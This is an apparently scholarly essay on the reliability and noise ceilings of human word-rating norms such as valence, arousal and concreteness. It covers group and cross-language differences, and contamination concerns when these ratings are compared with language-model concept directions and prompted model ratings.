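The published split-half reliabilities of the Warriner norms are 0.914 for valence, 0.689 for arousal and 0.770 for dominance. Warriner and colleagues don't state whether they applied the Spearman–Brown correction to these figures. If they did, the ceiling for arousal is √0.689 = 0.83. If not, the reliability of the full panel is 2 × 0.689 / 1.689 = 0.82, and the ceiling is √0.82 = 0.90. The table gives both ceilings for each property and a raw correlation of 0.60 as a percentage of each.

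| Property | Published reliability | Ceiling if already corrected | 0.60 as a share of it | Ceiling if not yet corrected | 0.60 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.914 | 0.96 | 63% | 0.98 | 61% |
| Arousal | 0.689 | 0.83 | 72% | 0.90 | 66% |
| Dominance | 0.770 | 0.88 | 68% | 0.93 | 64% |

There is evidence for both readings. Buechel and Hahn adjusted the reliabilities of several norm sets to a common panel of 20 raters but left the Warriner figures as they were, in effect treating them as uncorrected. A corrected value of 0.82 for arousal would also be close to the figures for other norm sets. The German and Polish figures are both 0.81, and *When the meaningless make sense*, a study of Spanish words and invented words, reports 0.82. But arousal reliabilities vary considerably with the words and the raters. *Emotional Prototypicality Ratings for 636 Chinese Words*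 reports 0.94, and *Unveiling the intensity–ambiguity relationships among affective and lexico-semantic variables in Chinese characters* reports values from 0.61 to 0.84 across eight lists of characters.

A better clue is that when Warriner and colleagues divided their raters by gender, age or education, the two groups' arousal averages correlated at only 0.467 to 0.516. Each division splits the panel roughly in half. If 0.689 were the uncorrected figure, random halves would correlate at 0.69, and real differences between the groups would have to explain the whole drop to about 0.5. If 0.689 is already corrected, random halves would correlate at 0.689 / (2 − 0.689) = 0.53, and small differences between the groups would explain the remaining gap. The lower ceiling of 0.83 is therefore more likely. The published file includes each word's standard deviation and number of ratings, so anyone who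 needs a firmer answer can apply the intraclass formula to it.

A correlation of 0.60 is well below every ceiling in the table, so noise alone can't explain the shortfall. Dividing 0.60 by the ceiling estimates how strongly the direction correlates with the true values. For arousal this gives 0.72, so the direction accounts for about half of the variance in the true values.

Dividing by the ceiling matters most when comparing properties. Suppose one direction correlates with valence at 0.60 and another with arousal at 0.55. Using the lower pair of ceilings, the arousal direction reaches 66% of its ceiling and the valence direction 63%, even though the valence direction has the higher raw correlation. Using the higher pair, both reach 61%. A paper that ranks concepts by raw correlation may therefore be ranking them partly by how well people agree about them.

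Cleaning the data also affects reliability. Warriner and colleagues reversed the ratings in 9% of the assignments because they correlated negatively with the averages. Those raters had presumably misread the scale, as someone who rates *jail* as delightful probably did. They then removed assignments that still correlated below 0.10, which left 95% of the original valence ratings but only 74% of those for dominance. Selecting raters for agreement makes the remaining ones agree more, even where people's opinions differ. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which collected readers' reactions to successive segments of 39 texts, is stricter and computes reliability without removing anyone. Its median reliability was 0.531 for valence, 0.348 for dominance and 0.262 for arousal. These are much lower than the figures for words, though passages from one text also differ less than words across a dictionary do.

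### How recent studies set their ceilings

Researchers who collect new ratings can choose the ceiling in advance by choosing the number of raters. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with 12 raters and checking whether the reliability exceeds 0.8, the value that gives a ceiling of 0.89. If it doesn't, the next step is to look for careless participants by correlating each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. If there are none, people really do differ in their ratings, and more raters are needed. Conde and colleagues give arousal as an example of a property on which people differ.

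Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for $k$ gives the number of raters needed to get from a reliability of $\rho$ to a target of $\rho^*$:

$$k=\frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho^*)}$$

For a panel of 12 with a reliability of 0.6 and a target of 0.8, this comes to (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.2) = 2.67 times as many raters, or 32 in total. Conde and colleagues get 1.6 for the same case and recommend 8 extra raters. This is an arithmetic slip, as 20 raters would reach a reliability of only 0.71. Raising the reliability of the Warriner arousal ratings from 0.689 to 0.8 would take about 44 people per word instead of 24. The target is realistic for most emotional properties. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, which covers 24,000 Dutch words, also used a target of 0.8 and reached it for everything except surprise.

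*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared two ways of estimating reliability. In its data, people had listed properties of words, and each word's score was the share of its properties that fell into a given category, such as emotion. Splitting the participants 1,000 times and correcting to the full panel gave 0.909 for abstract words and 0.968 for concrete ones. The intraclass method gave 0.916 and 0.969. This close agreement is encouraging for work with norm sets whose individual answers were never released, because the intraclass method needs only averages and standard deviations.

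However, Chlapanis and colleagues use "ceiling" in these comparisons to mean the correlation between two full panels, which is the reliability rather than its square root. This matters for another of their experiments, in which 21 language models rated 751 nouns on 14 properties. The best model's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.76. In the appendix, they give the ceiling as about 0.78 and conclude that the strongest models have essentially reached it. In the main text, they give it as 0.89, which leaves a clear gap. The square root of 0.78 is 0.88, so the two figures may well be the reliability and the noise ceiling for the same ratings. By the definition derived above, the best model is at about 86% of the ceiling, so the appendix's conclusion is wrong.

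Beating the reliability isn't a superhuman result. A noise-free predictor should match the published averages better than a second panel does, because the second panel's ratings contain errors of their own. Buechel and Hahn nevertheless call a model superhuman when it agrees with the published averages better than two groups of ten raters agree with each other. Their model, which predicts one type of emotion rating from another, reached 0.704 for arousal on words from the Warriner norms, which is above the reliability of 0.689 but far below the ceiling of 0.83.

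*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) does take the square root of the reliability. In the study, 921 people rated how strongly various properties apply to concepts, both in isolation and in sentences written to strengthen or weaken the connection. A knife, for instance, seems more harmful in a sentence about an injury than in one about chopping vegetables. For concepts in isolation, single raters had a reliability of only 0.40, but the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.84, which gives a ceiling of 0.92. The researchers then compared these averages with scores from a group of language models.

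| Condition | Reliability of eight raters | Ceiling | Models' correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept alone | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Sentence that weakens the property | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Sentence that strengthens the property | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 75% |

The models' raw correlations are lower for weakening sentences than for isolated concepts because the human ratings of those sentences are noisier. The last column shows no such decline. Kolling and colleagues also compared an older, separately collected set of human ratings with their own for isolated concepts, and the correlation reached 84% of the ceiling, close to the models' 80%. This kind of comparison is worth adding wherever a second set of norms exists, since even people asked a similar question don't reach 100%.

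Noise can also come from the model's side. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained image models to predict how authentic people find pictures. Ten versions of the same model, trained from different random starting points, gave somewhat different predictions. With noise on both sides, the highest correlation to expect is

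$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\rho_{\text{human}}\;\rho_{\text{model}}}$$

One could estimate the second term for a concept direction by building the direction twice, from different seed words or different texts, and correlating the two sets of projections. If that correlation were 0.80, the ceiling for arousal would fall from the human ceiling of 0.83 to 0.74. The lower ceiling is appropriate for testing whether the model represents the concept at all. But a direction that changes with the choice of seed words is a worse direction, so the human ceiling is the right one for judging whether a particular direction captures the concept it is named after.

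### Averages that describe nobody

The derivation assumes that the error variance is the same for every word, but for concreteness it isn't. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined the 14,592 nouns in the Brysbaert norms, which use a scale from 1 to 5. An average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 (a standard deviation of 0) or that half chose 1 and half chose 5 (a standard deviation of about 2). Hardly any nouns with an average near 3 had a standard deviation below 1. People tended to avoid the middle of the scale, so an average near 3 usually comes from some raters calling a word abstract and others calling it concrete. *Deed*, for example, can mean a legal document or a heroic act.

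As a result, the averages for mid-scale words are much less precise. With 25 raters, the standard error of a word's average is 0.1 if its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.4 if they have a standard deviation of 2. A ceiling computed over the whole list is too low for words such as *apple*, which nearly everyone considers concrete, and too high for words in the middle of the scale.

More raters would make the averages more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. If half of all English speakers call a word abstract and half call it concrete, a panel of a thousand will reliably produce an average of 3, even though nobody thinks the word is moderately concrete. Reliability would still approach 1, because it measures whether another panel would arrive at the same average, not whether the raters agree with each other.

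Pollock found the same pattern in ratings of imageability and of experience through individual senses. Valence ratings are better spread along their scale, but an average in the middle may still mean either that people have no feelings about a word or that their feelings are opposed. Pollock advises experimenters to choose words with low standard deviations. Someone testing a direction can run a secondary analysis on only such words. However, this mostly removes mid-scale words, which changes the range of the ratings, and that change itself affects the correlation.

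In an extreme case described in *Concreteness/abstractness ratings for two-character Chinese words in MELD-SCH* (Xu and Li, 2020), two earlier sets of Chinese concreteness ratings correlated at 0.04 over the 26 words they shared. Most of these words were near the middle of both scales, and Xu and Li suggest that disagreement among raters may explain the result. But when they collected new ratings for 9,877 words, these agreed well with one earlier set (a correlation of 0.75 in absolute value over 184 words) and not at all with the other (−0.04 over 693 words).

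Rater noise is unlikely to explain a correlation of zero over that many words. The question raters were asked is a better explanation. In the set that didn't match, the instructions defined concreteness as how easily one can think of an image or a scenario. Raters in that study judged *etiquette* and *discipline* more concrete than *traitor*, while raters in the other two studies judged them less concrete. Xu and Li also note that this set contained few very concrete or very abstract words. Their own lists had reliabilities averaging 0.95, which implies a ceiling of 0.97, but only for a direction that represents what their raters were asked about.

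### Choosing words can raise or lower the correlation

A correlation depends on how widely the tested words differ. Suppose that a direction correlates with the ratings at $r$ over a whole vocabulary, and that $u$ is the standard deviation of the ratings among the tested words divided by the standard deviation among all words. If the words were selected by their ratings, the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it is even, the correlation on the tested words is

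$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Suppose that a direction has a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings that follow a bell curve. If a researcher tests only the middle half of the words, $u$ is 0.38 and the correlation for the same direction falls to 0.27. With only the top and bottom tenths, $u$ is 1.80 and the correlation rises to 0.80. Testing with obvious examples, such as *murder* and *sunshine* for valence, therefore inflates the correlation.

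Range affects the ceiling too, because the noise stays the same while the differences between words grow or shrink. If the error variance is constant and the words were selected for some reason other than their ratings, the reliability on the tested words is

$$\rho'=1-\frac{1-\rho}{u^2}$$

If a list's arousal ratings had a standard deviation only 70% as large as that of the full Warriner vocabulary, their reliability would be 1 − 0.311 / 0.49 = 0.37, and the ceiling would be 0.60. A direction with a raw correlation of 0.60 would then match the ratings as well as the noise allows, whereas on the full vocabulary the same correlation would be 72% of the ceiling. Researchers should therefore compute the ceiling for the words they test instead of copying the reliability from the original publication.

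Conde and colleagues describe a check in which about 20 people each rated either 100 words chosen to span a wide range of valence or 100 chosen to span a wide range of arousal. Language-model estimates correlated with these ratings at more than 0.9. For arousal, this is above the likely ceiling of 0.83 for the Warriner norms, even though those norms have slightly more raters per word. Choosing words with a wide range raises both the correlation and its ceiling, so the result can't be compared with one from a random sample of words.

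The ceiling also varies within a norm set, which an overall reliability doesn't show. For arousal, it ranges from 0.78 to 0.92 across the eight lists of Chinese characters and from 0.86 to 0.95 across the 25 questionnaires of the Spanish study. Someone who tests a direction on words from only a few lists may be using much noisier ratings than the published figure suggests.

### The number of words

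Even with noise-free ratings, a correlation over a small sample of words would be uncertain, because another sample would give a different result. The usual way to express this is Fisher's interval. One transforms the correlation to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of words, and transforms both ends back. This gives a 95% confidence interval. For a correlation of 0.60:

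| Words | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 | 1.36 |
| 45 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.15 |

Six words are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. In the invented example with six animals, the size direction correlated with the size ratings at 0.92, but the confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.99. Hollowell's correlation of 0.72 between a principal component and pleasantness ratings for 45 emotion words has an interval from 0.54 to 0.84, which rules out chance but leaves open whether the match is moderate or very good. Kozlowski and colleagues' 301 words are enough to distinguish their weakest directions, at about 0.3, from their strongest, at about 0.7.

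*A database of words and pictures for investigating phonological-semantic processing and interaction* sets a good example by reporting the correlation between arousal ratings of pictures and of the corresponding words as 0.671, with an interval from 0.573 to 0.750. Fisher's formula assumes that the words are independent. Lists that contain *happy*, *happiness* and *happily* violate this assumption, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives. One remedy is to resample the list many times, keeping related words together, and see how much the correlation varies.

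Adding words to the test narrows the interval around the correlation but doesn't raise the ceiling, which depends on how many people rated each word. With all 13,915 words of the Warriner norms, the interval around 0.60 would shrink to about 0.01 on either side, but the ceiling for arousal would still be about 0.83. A thousand raters per word would bring the ceiling close to 1, but the interval for a 45-word test would still be nearly 0.4 wide.

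Both kinds of uncertainty can affect the same result. Suppose a direction correlates with arousal at 0.60 over 45 words, and the ceiling for those words is 0.83. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by the ceiling gives a range of 45% to 92% of the ceiling, so the direction could be mediocre or nearly perfect. With 300 words and the same correlation and ceiling, the range is 63% to 80%.

Even this is too optimistic for short lists, because it treats the ceiling as known. Reliability is an estimate, and it can be very wrong when there are few items. In *LitArc-Bench*, where each text had only seven segments, the estimated reliability for arousal was negative for 11 of the 39 texts. A negative number has no real square root, so those texts have no ceiling to compare a model with.

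## Whose judgements do the ratings record?

Recruiting more raters makes an average more precise, but it is still the average of the kind of people who took part. For the largest English norm sets, these were mostly Mechanical Turk workers living in the US in 2012 and 2013. A direction that matches these sets reflects the average judgement of that population. Older Americans, Polish speakers or the same raters ten years later might have answered differently, and the size of the difference depends a great deal on the property being rated.

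### Raters of the large English sets

Brysbaert and colleagues kept concreteness ratings from 4,237 people. Of these, 36% were between 17 and 25, and 1% were over 65. About 45% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 9% had no education beyond high school. Women supplied 57% of the valid data. The researchers excluded anyone who wasn't a native speaker of English.

The Warriner norms came from 1,827 raters in the US. About 60% were women, 56% were 30 or younger, 12% were 50 or older, and most had been to college. The respondents to Kozlowski and colleagues' survey were closer to the general population, but they too were all in the US.

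The choice of raters probably has little effect on whether *apple* is rated as concrete. Valence ratings, however, partly record attitudes. The Warriner raters judged *police officer* negative and *firefighter* positive, and they rated *lawyer*, *dentist* and *manager* below the typical word. A valence direction that ranked *police officer* above *firefighter* would score lower in the correlation test, even if people in another country would rank the two the same way as the direction did.

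### Men and women, young and old

When Warriner and colleagues divided their raters by gender, age or education, the two groups' average arousal ratings correlated less with each other (0.467 to 0.516) than the English ratings did with those from other languages (0.575 to 0.759). Taken at face value, this means that American men and women agree less with each other about arousal than Americans do with speakers of other languages.

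Most of this oddity comes from the small size of the groups. Each has about a dozen raters per word, and even random halves of the panel would probably correlate at only 0.53. Dividing the observed correlations by 0.53 estimates the groups' true agreement at 0.89 to 0.98. For the comparisons between languages, if the full English panel has a reliability of 0.689 and we assume 0.8 for the other norm set, the two could correlate at up to √(0.689 × 0.8) = 0.74. Dividing by 0.74 gives 0.78 to 1.02. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so these estimates are rough, but they give no reason to think that gender, age or education divides people more than language does. If 0.689 instead describes half the panel, the groups agree at only 0.68 to 0.75, and more of the disagreement is real.

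Warriner and colleagues consider the group differences quite limited. Fewer than 100 words per property differed significantly at the 1% level, except in arousal ratings compared by education, where nearly 200 did. These counts are weak evidence for or against group differences. About 139 of the 13,915 words would pass that threshold by chance even if the groups agreed perfectly. But with a dozen raters in each group, a word's average arousal ratings have to differ by more than two and a half points on the nine-point scale to be significant.

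The differences occur in particular topics, which is better evidence that they are real. Men rated words for weapons higher than women did on all three properties, meaning that the words made them feel happier, more stirred and more in control. The gap was significant for firearms and for *bow*. Men also mostly rated taboo words and sexual terms higher. Warriner and colleagues recommend the overall averages for general use, but advise researchers to consider gender when they study these topics. Researchers can do this with the published file, which lists separate averages for men and women, younger and older raters, and more and less educated raters.

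Studies that deliberately recruited older people can provide better evidence about age. *Affective Norms for Italian Words in Older Adults* compares older and younger Italians' ratings of about 1,100 words. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.93 for valence, 0.74 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. Younger people's arousal ratings were also half a point higher on average, though such a general shift does not affect a correlation.

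In *Age-Related Differences in Affective Norms for Chinese Words (AANC)*, 276 of 2,061 words fell into a different category (negative, neutral or positive) depending on the raters' age group. Many of these words may have been close to a boundary, where a small difference in rating can change the category. But *midterm exams* scored 2.72 among younger adults and 5.41 among older ones, who no longer have to sit them. Söderholm, Häyry and colleagues (2013), in *Valence and Arousal Ratings for 420 Finnish Nouns by Age and Gender*, found only weak effects of age or gender among 996 Finnish speakers. Age and gender seem to matter little for valence except on certain topics, but their effect on arousal is less certain.

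### Valence, arousal and dominance in other languages

Researchers who lack ratings in a language can translate its words into English and use the English ratings. Warriner and colleagues think this works, and that it works better for valence and dominance than for arousal. The evidence for valence is strong. Dodds, Clark and colleagues collected ratings for 100,000 words in ten languages, including Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, and found that words largely keep their emotional content in translation (*Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, 2014).

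Even within one language, people agree less about arousal than about valence. *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words* (Chan and Tse, 2024) reports ratings of 25,281 words by 1,080 students in Hong Kong. Over 9,125 shared words, these ratings correlated with ratings from mainland China at 0.87 for valence and 0.62 for arousal. The reliabilities in Hong Kong were 0.91 and 0.74. If the mainland ratings were equally reliable, removing the noise would raise the correlations to about 0.96 and 0.84. Noise therefore explains nearly all of the disagreement about valence but only part of the disagreement about arousal. A direction that represented mainland arousal judgements perfectly would correlate at only about 0.72 with the Hong Kong ratings.

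Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared directions instead of individual ratings. They took static word embeddings for English, Polish and French that had been rotated into a common space, so that translations lie close together, and fitted a direction to each language's ratings. In the version used for the comparison, each entry of the direction is the correlation between the corresponding entry of the word vectors and the ratings, divided by that word-vector entry's standard deviation. The cosine similarity between two languages' directions measures how closely they agree. The table gives 95% intervals.

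| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English–French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish–French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

All the directions agreed far better than chance. For English and Polish, people clearly share valence most and dominance least. This doesn't fit Warriner and colleagues' view that dominance translates better than arousal, though raters in the two dominance studies may not have been asked quite the same question. Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared, but the comparison between Polish and French shows no evidence that it is shared more than arousal. The French directions are also noisier, because they rest on only 993 words, compared with 3,584 for Polish and 13,541 for English, and noise in a direction lowers its similarity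 to any other.

To interpret the differences, Sikora and colleagues subtracted one language's direction from the other's and looked for groups of words at each end of the result. For arousal, the Polish end had words for killing and illness, while the English end had words such as *colorful* and *ornamental*. For dominance, the Polish end had words for monarchs and terrorists, while the English end had words for kitchens, meals and reports.

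Such lists may not reflect national character. Other groups consisted of Polish towns or Québécois surnames, and one contained *unblocked* and *indeffed*, which look like Wikipedia editors' jargon for blocked accounts. These groups come from the text used to train the embeddings, and that text could also have produced some of the more meaningful-looking contrasts. Sikora and colleagues therefore treat the contrasts as hypotheses to test on people.

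### Concreteness in other languages

Concreteness ratings seem to transfer well between languages for nouns. In *Do Concreteness Norms Transfer Across Languages?*, Truzman, Rein and Halai (2026) had 36 Hebrew speakers rate 60 nouns and 200 verbs, and 36 English speakers rate the English versions of the verbs. The Hebrew noun ratings correlated with the Brysbaert norms at about 0.90. For verbs, the Hebrew and English speakers' ratings correlated at only 0.75 to 0.77.

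Truzman and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in how stable noun and verb meanings are, but part of it is noise in the ratings. Reliability was 0.93 for the Hebrew nouns, 0.79 for the Hebrew verbs and 0.84 for the English verbs. If these figures describe the full panels, the verb correlation would be 0.92 to 0.95 without noise. The noun correlation would be about 0.97, assuming the Brysbaert norms are as reliable as the Hebrew ratings. Under these assumptions, correcting for noise removes more than half of the gap.

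Correlations with the Brysbaert norms also varied with the form of the verb the researchers looked up, from 0.67 to 0.84 across the base form, the *-ing* form and the past tense. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with human ratings of verbs at 0.67 to 0.77, about as well as Hebrew and English speakers agree with each other.

For many languages, the only large concreteness lists are automatic estimates. Thompson and Lupyan (2018), in *Automatic Estimation of Lexical Concreteness in 77 Languages*, trained a regression to predict human ratings from word vectors, then applied it to other languages through aligned vectors. Estimates derived from English correlated at 0.75 with Dutch people's ratings. *Concreteness and imageability lexicon MEGA.HR-Crossling* uses Croatian ratings to predict English ones, with correlations of about 0.8 for concreteness and 0.7 for imageability. Errors in the regression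 and the alignment lower these correlations, so people's ratings probably agree more closely across languages than the figures suggest.

Estonian is a useful case because human ratings came after the automatic ones. Earlier researchers had machine-translated the English concreteness norms and used the results to train an algorithm that rates a word from the words that appear near it. Proos and Aigro (2023), in *Concreteness ratings for 36,000 Estonian words*, then collected ratings from 2,278 Estonian speakers, and the two sets correlated at 0.71. On a concreteness scale from 0 to 10, people rated the word for *rule* 9.4, while the algorithm rated it 1.8. Proos and Aigro suggest that this is because rules affect people directly and strongly, but the texts that mention them are full of abstract words. They also found that the algorithm rated metaphorical compounds such as *ball wizard* as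 too concrete, because these compounds appear in reports of physical events.

The figure of 0.71 reflects errors in the translation and the algorithm as well as any real disagreement between Estonians and Americans, so it doesn't measure how well they agree. The raters also differ in more than language. Among the Estonians, 87% were women, 70% had a university degree, and the average age was 44.

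A similar problem affects sensory ratings. Sight dominates the Lancaster norms. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026), however, sight or an action of some body part is strongest for barely half of the words, and sensations inside the body are strongest for 39%. Chen and colleagues attribute the high share of bodily sensations to their sample of words, drawn largely from earlier studies of particular kinds of vocabulary. They also note that large norm sets are still rare outside the Indo-European languages, so English is often compared with its relatives.

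### Age of acquisition in other languages

The best cross-language data on age of acquisition come from a project that used the same method for every language. *Age of acquisition of 299 words in seven languages* (Łuniewska, Wodniecka and colleagues, 2019) added seven languages to the 25 in *Ratings of age of acquisition of 299 words across 25 languages*. Noise-corrected correlations between the new languages and the earlier 25 ranged from 0.46 between Malay and Hungarian to 0.94 between Czech and Slovak, and averaged 0.77.

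Estimates mostly agree best between speakers of related languages, but living in the same place may also increase agreement. The Western Armenian speakers in the study lived in Lebanon, and their estimates correlated at 0.84 with those of Lebanese Arabic speakers. Children's lives also have much in common everywhere. *Measurement of age-of-acquisition in morphologically rich languages* points out that early vocabularies in many languages consist of names for caregivers, common objects such as *bottle*, and everyday expressions such as *hi*.

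These results cover a narrow part of the vocabulary. All 299 words are easy to draw and were chosen because preschool children might know them. Łuniewska and colleagues think adults may be better at guessing when a child learns *ball* than an abstract word, so agreement on abstract words could be lower. But a list of only early words leaves little variation in age, which tends to lower the correlations. The researchers also recruited mainly through academic networks, so the raters may have had similar backgrounds despite living on different continents. An average correlation of 0.77 justifies using translated ages for a rough comparison over everyday words, but not for a test on words like *mortgage* or *theorem*.

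### Changes over time

The concreteness ratings show little sign of being out of date, although most current language models learned from text that people wrote long after 2013. The Brysbaert norms agree closely with the MRC database, whose ratings go back to the 1960s.

Feelings about words can change faster. *Online search trends and word-related emotional response during COVID-19 lockdown in Italy* reports new ratings of 60 words from people living under lockdown. Valence and dominance both fell by about 0.6 points compared with earlier Italian norms, and arousal fell by 0.2. The change in valence was statistically significant for 26 of the 60 words. But the new valence ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.98, because the words kept almost the same order. The order changed more for arousal and dominance, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.79.

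A general drop in mood would hardly affect a correlation test, then, but the test could still be wrong about individual words. *Mask* may well have had different associations in 2012 than in 2021. Sixty words are too few to find many such cases. Kyröläinen, Luke and colleagues provide a much larger set in *Valence norms for 3,600 English words collected during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Someone testing a direction could compare the two sets of English ratings and separately check the words whose valence changed most.

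### Where a mismatch in another language comes from

A valence direction built from English seed words might match English ratings well but Chinese ratings badly. This could happen because the model represents valence differently in Chinese, or because the Chinese ratings or the translation are flawed.

Chan and Tse's comparisons show how misleading a norm set can be. Their ratings agree well with one mainland set, but with another, over 1,100 words, the correlation was 0.38 for valence, 0.21 for arousal and close to zero for concreteness and imageability. This second set appears to be the one that also failed to match Xu and Li's concreteness ratings. The unusual instructions for concreteness can't explain why valence also disagrees. The difference between Hong Kong and the mainland can't explain it either, since the correlation with the other mainland set is 0.87. The data may contain an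 error, though nobody has demonstrated one. A researcher who tested a model's concept directions against only this set would probably blame the model for the poor match.

The first check should be to correlate the Chinese ratings with another Chinese set, which would have exposed this problem. The second is to correlate them with the English ratings of the same words in translation. If bilingual checkers approve the translations and the human ratings still disagree, the two populations differ or answered different questions, and no single ordering of the words could match both sets of ratings. The model becomes the likely cause only if people agree across the two languages and the direction still fails in Chinese. Even then, the model may have a good valence direction for Chinese that differs from the one built with English words.

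### Testing whose view a direction encodes

Differences between groups can also be put to use. If two groups rate the same words differently, one can ask whose ratings a direction follows more closely. Simply correlating the projections with each group's ratings is a poor way to find out, because the groups agree on most words and the two correlations will be nearly equal. A better way is to separate what the groups share from what divides them. If $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are the two groups' average ratings of word $i$, one fits

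$$p_i=a+b\,\frac{y_i^A+y_i^B}{2}+c\,(y_i^A-y_i^B)+\text{error}$$

to the projections $p_i$. If the direction follows group A exactly, $c$ equals $b/2$. If it follows group B, $c$ equals $-b/2$, and a value of zero means that it lies halfway between them.

The difficulty is that differences between averages are much noisier than the averages themselves. If both groups' ratings have reliability $\rho$, equal variance and a correlation of $r_{AB}$, the reliability of the difference is

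$$\rho_{\text{diff}}=\frac{\rho-r_{AB}}{1-r_{AB}}$$

For the arousal groups in the Warriner norms, $\rho$ is about 0.53 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.467 to 0.516, so the reliability of the difference is between 0.02 and 0.11. Noise would shrink $c$ to roughly a tenth of its true size or less, and a direction that fully matched men's judgements would look almost neutral. The valence ratings from younger and older Italians are more promising. If both panels had a reliability of 0.97 (an assumed figure), the reliability of the difference would be 0.04 / 0.07 = 0.57.

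Alternatively, one could focus on topics that men and women are known to rate differently. For weapons, one would fit the relation between projections and ratings on other words, use it to predict a valence rating for each weapon, and see whether the predictions are closer to men's or women's averages. But a low prediction needn't mean that the model reflects women's judgements. Weapons often appear in reports of crime and war, which could lower their projections regardless of people's opinions of weapons. It would help to include topics that women rate higher than men do, because a general tendency for negative contexts to lower projections would then not consistently look like agreement with women.

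Sikora and colleagues tried part of this by fitting a separate direction to each population's ratings. But their design can't isolate the raters' views, because the words and the text behind the embeddings changed along with the raters. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) uses the same model throughout, tells it to answer as different people, such as a native Dutch speaker who knows no other language, and asks whether a word is positive or negative. This tests the model's answers rather than a direction. In its prompts, the Dutch speaker also judges romanised Chinese words and the Chinese speaker Dutch ones, so the answers can't be compared with either group's ratings of its own vocabulary. The Italian ratings avoid both problems, because two age groups rated the same words in the same language, and a researcher could compare both sets of ratings with a single direction in one model.

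## Are the ratings independent of the model?

Human ratings are an independent check on a direction only if the two agree because both reflect the concept. They can also agree for three other reasons. The model may have seen the published ratings during training, a problem called contamination. The researcher may have fitted the direction to the same ratings or to closely related ones. Or a language model may have produced some of the ratings, because researchers openly used one to fill gaps in a norm set or crowd workers secretly had a chatbot answer for them.

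Psychologists collected the Brysbaert, Warriner, Glasgow and Lancaster ratings years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the raters could not have used it to answer. These ratings have also been online for years, so they are the most likely to be in a model's training data. Newly collected ratings are less likely to be in the training data, but some raters may have used a chatbot.

### How closely prompted models reproduce human ratings

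Much of the evidence on contamination comes from studies that ask models for ratings. Researchers give a model the instructions that human raters received, add a word and ask for a number. Some take the most probable answer, while others weight every possible answer $v$ by the probability that the model assigns to it:

$$\hat y=\sum_v v\,P(v)$$

For example, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery" in *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025). The model's top three answers were 2, 3 and 1, with probabilities of 0.768, 0.195 and 0.037. Averaging the answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives a rating of 2.158.

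Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, compared GPT-4's answers with human ratings from six data sets. The table gives Spearman correlations for the two data sets that cover the most properties.

| Ratings | GPT-4's correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Glasgow Norms, ambiguous words with hints | concreteness 0.81, valence 0.76, imageability 0.74, age of acquisition 0.72, familiarity 0.71, size 0.69, arousal 0.66, gender 0.47, dominance 0.39 |
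| Senses, words in sentences | touch 0.75, smell 0.71, sight 0.66, hearing 0.66, taste 0.63, sensations inside the body 0.55 |
| Actions, words in sentences | hand or arm 0.64, torso 0.58, foot or leg 0.56, mouth or throat 0.56, head 0.45 |

Other studies also find weaker agreement for the senses and for actions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI and two Google models rate about 4,442 words that appear in both the Glasgow and the Lancaster norms. All four models matched people better on the Glasgow properties. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives GPT-4's median correlation as 0.77 for the seven Glasgow properties and 0.57 for the eleven Lancaster ones. For GPT-3.5, the medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

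In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) compared seven Glasgow properties with the six senses and found the same gap across eight models. Even GPT-4o, the best model, had much lower correlations for the senses. Gemma 2 9B gave *lemon* a taste rating of 0.01 out of 5, while people gave it 4.45. Conde and colleagues suggest that the models lack bodily experience, though the models trained on images did no better on sight than those trained only on text.

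The largest study is by Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*. They had ten openly available models rate 107,083 words on 14 properties, five times each, which produced 74.9 million ratings. Averaged over the properties, the models' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. Kriegmair and Wulff then split each rating into parts:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\epsilon_{ijk}$$

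Here $y_{ijk}$ is the rating that model $j$ gives word $i$ on attempt $k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\tau_i$ is the part of the word's rating that the models share, $\beta_j$ is a model's general tendency to rate high or low (response bias), $\iota_{ij}$ is its consistent deviation on that word (idiosyncrasy), and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is random variation.

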